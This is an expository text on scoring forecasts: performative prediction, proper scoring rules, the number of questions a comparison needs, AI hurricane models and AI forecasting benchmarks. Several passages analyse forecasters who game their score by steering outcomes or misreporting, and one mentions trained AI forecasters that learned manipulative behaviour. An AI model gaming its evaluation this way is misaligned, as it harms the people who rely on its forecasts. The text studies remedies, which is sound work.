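The only correct forecast has the worst expected Brier score. A newspaper that forecasts 0 is wrong, since one bank in ten will still suffer a run, but its expected penalty is less than half that of an honest newspaper. The Brier score is proper only if the forecaster can't influence the event. The expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the actual chance, and the newspaper can reduce the second term by making the event more predictable. The log score has the same problem. A forecast of 0 has an infinite expected penalty, but the newspaper still does best by forecasting about 0.04 or 0.96, which has an expected penalty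 of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the honest forecast.

A calibration test would give the opposite result. If the newspaper gives each of a thousand banks a probability of 0 of suffering a run, around a hundred will suffer one and the error will be obvious, whereas if it gives each a probability of 0.5, it will be perfectly calibrated.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence the outcome performative and defines two standards for them. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. In the bank example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal and a forecast of 0.5 is stable.

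Developers often respond to changing data by retraining a model on the latest outcomes. If the newspaper first publishes a forecast of 0 and then always publishes the most recent frequency of runs, its forecasts will be 0, 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on. Each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, which is the honest forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty has a suitable shape and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak.

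In a variation on one of their examples, the best-scoring forecast is close to the honest one. The chance of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The honest forecast, which equals the chance it produces, is 0.722. The best-scoring forecast is 0.75, which produces an actual chance of 0.725. This exaggeration improves the expected Brier score only from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

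### Whether any scoring rule can restore honesty

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast over the only honest one. If the outcome's probabilities depend on the forecast through a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

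They also limit how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the resulting chance of the event. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, this gap is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the coin example, the forecast is 0.75 and the resulting chance is 0.725, so the gap equals the limit of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. When the influence is weak, a low Brier score is therefore still good evidence that the forecast is roughly correct.

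For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the forecast with the best expected score as close to honest as a tester likes, if the tester knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, the stakes under these rules vary enormously, and a forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds but only a few cents for the same error near one half. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no event, in a model that includes audits.

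Another remedy is to penalise only the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows how to estimate that gap from repeated cases. The tester squares the difference between the forecast and the observed frequency *f*, then subtracts *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1) to correct for random variation in *n* cases. If the newspaper forecasts 0 for 100 banks and ten suffer runs, its penalty is 0.0091. If it forecasts 0.5 and 50 suffer runs, the penalty is −0.0025, so the honest forecast gets the lower penalty. However, this method also removes the reward for knowing more. Unless the tester groups the days by barometer reading, forecaster A, who always says 0.5, would do as well as B.

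When several forecasts are self-consistent, honesty doesn't determine which one to make. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would come true if published. A newspaper that retrains on the latest frequency will end up at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. Either record would be perfectly calibrated, but neither would show that the other forecast would also have come true, a fact that an accurate model of the bank should include.

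Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it many people fall ill, so every forecast is wrong. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects make accurate economic forecasting generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a self-consistent forecast exists under certain conditions.

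Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always be calibrated, however people respond to the forecasts. His proof uses the same kind of method that lets an ignorant forecaster pass a calibration test, and the resulting forecasts can be just as uninformative. In his example, the event's probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 lower when it is more than 0.5. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while always forecasting 0 would score 0.01.

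### Forecasting the result of each possible action

Boeken and colleagues solve the Covid-19 problem by forecasting the outcome of each policy separately. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials decide, because it affects the number of cases only through their decision. These are forecasts about interventions, like the forecasts for the lamps, and a tester can check only the forecast for the policy that officials choose.

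When forecasts determine which action is taken, a forecaster can sometimes improve her score by lying. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%, and a doctor always gives the treatment with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the doctor chooses A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If she says that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and her expected score improves to 0.1875. Half as many patients recover, but her record is perfectly calibrated because nobody receives A and her false forecast is never tested. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, applying an ordinary scoring rule to the chosen action can't solve it.

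The doctor could instead choose treatments partly at random and divide each penalty by the probability of the treatment she gave. The expected penalty is then the sum of the Brier scores for A and B, whichever treatment she favours. It is 0.4375 for the honest forecaster and 0.5275 for the dishonest one. But this method requires giving some patients the worse treatment.

Paying the forecaster for each cure avoids that drawback. She then wants the doctor to choose the better treatment, A, but any forecasts that rank A above B will serve her purpose, even if they are inaccurate. Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score for the chosen treatment, which makes her forecast for A accurate too, though her forecast for B still goes untested. The score has to be small enough that she can't gain by steering the doctor to B, so the doctor needs to know roughly how much better one treatment is than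 the other.

In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), forecasters compete, and each gains only what the others lose. An easily predicted treatment helps all of them equally, so none of them gains by steering the doctor towards it. In a simple simulated environment, training forecasters this way improved their accuracy and the decisions based on their forecasts, and could remove manipulative behaviour they had learned earlier.

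## What real forecasting records can show

Forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, so nobody can improve a forecast's score by influencing the storm, and ordinary proper scoring rules work. But real records are often short, and somebody chose which forecasts to include.

### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Two forecasters of similar ability can get very different Brier scores (lower is better) for the same event. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and one forecaster says 62.5% while the other says 42.5%. The first forecaster's score is lower by 0.19 if the event happens and higher by 0.21 if it doesn't. The second forecaster is therefore better by 0.01 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2.

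Over *n* independent questions of this kind, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A gap of 0.01 reaches that threshold at about 1,540 questions, when √*n* = 1.96 × 0.2/0.01 = 39.2. Even with that many questions, the measured gap will fall short of significance about half the time, by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 3,140 questions, and a 90% chance about 4,200. By comparison, the Chicago rain forecaster's record had 2,820 forecasts. A gap of 0.05 reaches 1.96 standard errors after only about 60 questions.

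These figures are for independent questions, and related questions provide less information. Forecasters update a hurricane's predicted path several times a day, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there are 20 forecasts for each of 20 storms, and any two score differences from the same storm have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be for independent forecasts, so the 400 forecasts provide about as much information as 38 independent ones. Questions about an oil price, an election and a stock index can also be related, if one war affects all three.

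Easy questions also do little to tell forecasters apart. If two forecasters both give 99% to half of the events in a test, those questions halve the average gap between them, and the tester still needs 1,540 of the hard questions.

The choice of questions can reverse a ranking. If one forecaster understands elections and another understands oil prices, which of them scores higher may depend on the subjects the questions cover. A good average can also hide a weakness in one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

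### How well AI models forecast hurricanes

Weather forecasters have the richest records, and AI models now produce some of the best forecasts. A typical AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of data about the global atmosphere. It receives the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the process using its own predictions. Nobody gives it the equations of motion that conventional weather models solve.

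In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model they trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score. They tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, each time using a version trained only on earlier years. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The error in its three-day forecasts of wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American hurricane model.

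DeepMind's model has also done well on live forecasts. Michael Lowry, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), compares forecasts issued up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted wind speed about as well as the center did.

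Lowry's main complaint is that the model's forecasts jump around. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the model's predicted path swung back and forth much more than the center's, although the model's average error was smaller. A gambler who bets on revisions could profit from these swings if a jump east makes a jump west more likely, but he could also profit from gradual changes if one small shift east makes another more likely. Lowry says the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because steady forecasts make it easier to decide whether to evacuate.

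Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the European Centre's conventional system on 178 tropical cyclones. A DeepMind model called FGN gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. If the two systems were equally good and the storms independent, the chance of FGN doing at least this well would be about 1 in 20 million. When the difference between two systems is this large, 41 storms can be enough to show which one forecasts better.

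Chalumeau and colleagues included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so their comparison doesn't show how often each system predicts a hurricane that never forms. They acknowledge that measuring this would require cases without cyclones. They also left out 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few of the forecasts contained a storm that matched the real one.

The same models did worse on wind speed. FGN and another DeepMind model, GenCast, predicted peak winds that were too weak. This is probably partly because their training data describe the atmosphere on a grid with cells about 28 km wide, which smooths out a storm's strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones largely avoids the problem because Alet and colleagues also trained it on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms.

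A biased forecast can still contain useful information. The European Centre's own AI model greatly underestimated the strength of storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as persistent in such models. Lowry reports that the paper's correction cut the model's errors to about a third of their original size in tests on the 2025 season. As with the forecaster who exaggerated what the barometer showed, much of the error was in how the model converted what it had learned into a forecast.

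DeepMind's researchers haven't been able to tell from their model's forecasting skill what it has learned. Hurricane intensity depends partly on processes near the storm's centre that are too small for a 28 km grid, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the model forecasts intensity so well without resolving them.

### Testing the physics with weather that never happened

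A tester can also give an AI weather model an invented atmosphere and see what it predicts. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They started with the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any real day in the model's training data, and added a disturbance in one place. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance takes time to spread. Nothing in the training forced the model to reproduce this delay, and Hakim and Masanam expected the disturbance to change the predicted weather everywhere at once.

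Instead, the effects spread gradually in all four of their experiments. In one, they created an area of low pressure about 5 km above the ground, with no wind around it. Air should rush towards the low, then turn because of the Earth's rotation until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after an hour, blowing inwards, and about 10 after three hours. After six hours it had turned until it was nearly circling the low, roughly as fast as theory predicts.

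In another experiment, the researchers placed weak storms over the tropical Atlantic. Storms that began with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals below normal didn't develop, while stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and when the researchers removed all the water vapour from a storm that had previously grown rapidly, the storm died out.

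This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than which weather patterns usually follow which. But nobody could observe the right answers, so Hakim and Masanam judged the results by theory and earlier simulations. They chose the experiments themselves, compared the results mostly by eye, and didn't run the same experiments on a conventional model. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found Pangu-Weather's forecast of Hurricane Lee noisy and unrealistic, and questioned whether the model gives a physically consistent picture of the atmosphere.

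In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found a clearer failure in Pangu-Weather. They ran the model from pairs of almost identical starting conditions and measured how fast the forecasts diverged. In conventional models, very small differences grow very quickly at first. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with nearly perfect measurements. In Pangu-Weather, the smallest differences didn't grow this rapidly. That result would wrongly imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

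If meteorologists made their measurements 1,000 times more accurate, errors would have to double about ten times to grow as large as today's measurement errors. Forecasts would then stay useful for about 20 days longer if small errors double every two days, but only about ten hours longer if they double every hour.

When Selz and Craig made the starting differences as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like a conventional model. Every real forecast starts with errors of about that size, so no record of issued forecasts would have revealed the fault. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, a 2026 follow-up, examines whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate AI models. It may not matter to someone who wants next week's forecast, but the model gives the wrong answer about how predictable the atmosphere is.

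### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI model could learn about the strongest hurricanes from weaker ones. They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another was trained without any storms in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. They then tested both of these versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

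The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong storms couldn't accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, so failing on the strongest ones barely affects a global average. The guesser in cumulative Connect-4 got a nearly perfect average for the same reason.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model after removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin, so the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins. It seems to have learned something general about strong storms, but it needed examples of them.

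In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that conventional models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did. The success of WeatherNext Cyclones doesn't contradict Sun's result, because the model was trained on data that included many strong storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that produced rainstorms more extreme than any in its training data, resembling some that the researchers had withheld. In *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), Hakim and Agrawal used a weather model to search for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that would send it towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. These last two studies show that models can produce unprecedented storms, but not that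 they can predict when one will occur or how strong it will be.

Chalumeau and colleagues checked whether the models that underestimated wind speeds still reproduced the relation between wind and pressure, in which stronger storms have lower central pressure. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's, compared with −0.88 in the European Centre's analyses of the actual weather. FGN's training had scored each variable at each place separately, so it didn't directly reward reproducing the relation. But Chalumeau and colleagues point out that reproducing a physical relation doesn't show that a model has learned the mechanism behind it.

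### Live tests of general forecasting

Two projects test AI forecasts of politics, economics and other subjects by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so the AI can't have already seen the answers. One is FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 forecasting bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer and combined their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

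The main comparison uses a head-to-head score, on which higher is better and zero means the teams did equally well. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is calculated by dividing the probability they gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03. On a single question, they would score about −20 if they gave 50% to what happened and the professionals gave 61%. In spring 2026, the bots averaged −1.25.

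*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points that summer. This is like assigning a probability of 50.13% instead of 50% to what happened. The two-sided *p*-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

That difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the teams are equal. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 6 for the bots. If the professionals' true lead were 0.26 points, Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions for it to reach significance.

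The spring results also depended on the kind of question. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions but led by 3.47 on questions with a continuous numerical answer. If the questions had been split evenly between these two kinds, the same averages would have put the bots slightly ahead, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. The average scores were still close because the bots often won by larger margins.

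The other project is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions.

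The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute says that the results fit parity better than a win for AI, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, although it adds that the sample is small.

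### News, base rates and other people's opinions

A forecaster can do well on these tests by using what other people know. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying it. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

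| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market's probability | 51.5 |
| The same models, with it | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies it | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's test models did little better than always answering 50% when they weren't given the market's probability, and they still did worse than copying that probability when they were given it. Like the tracker in Minecraft, a forecaster who copies the market can score well without a model of the events. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after he corrected for the number of entries tested.

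Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. The system's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.040). Dominus argues that the correction for 527 tests is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before his analysis. If he is right, their scores are fairly good evidence that they added information of their own. But the scores alone don't show whether that information came from fresher news or from a better understanding of events.

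News matters in FutureEval too. Metaculus runs its own bots to compare language models, and in spring the 12 best all used the same news service. One based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, while one based on xAI's Grok 4 averaged 6.2. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be chance. If it isn't, it probably reflects a difference between the language models, since the two bots used the same news service and nearly the same instructions.

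Those instructions also include the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice, and a bot can follow it without knowing anything about a particular event. Like the lazy forecaster in the desert town, a bot can get a good score this way if most of the events in the questions don't happen by the deadline. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that most of one model's wins in a comparison came from correctly doubting that something would happen by a deadline.

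A combined forecast can be more accurate than any of the forecasts that go into it. If the right probability is 70% and two forecasters say 50% and 90%, each is off by 20 percentage points, but their average is exactly right. In spring 2026, the best individual bot trailed the professionals' team by 4.51 points, while the team of ten bots trailed by 1.25. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, yet the two teams were nearly level, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. Adding more bots didn't always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

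The bots may still have a model of the world. Superforecasters also read the news, use base rates and look at market prices, and choosing the right base rate for an unusual event takes some understanding of it. But a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show how much of that understanding a system has, or whether it would still forecast well if the usual patterns changed.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of that year, and then it did. One such miss is weak evidence that the forecasters' model is inaccurate, since events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent,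 because one mistaken assumption about the speed of progress would affect all of these forecasts.

Alexander also reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. One such question is how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. These questions come closer to testing whether a system has an accurate model, because it often can't answer them from base rates or market prices. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show the effect of the election result, since a bad economy could both decide the election and lead to the crash.

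The institute plans to study this using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the effects of the change directly. They could then compare how accurately an AI forecasts ordinary games with how accurately it forecasts the effects of each change. A program that did well on ordinary games but badly on the changes would have learned how games usually go but not why.
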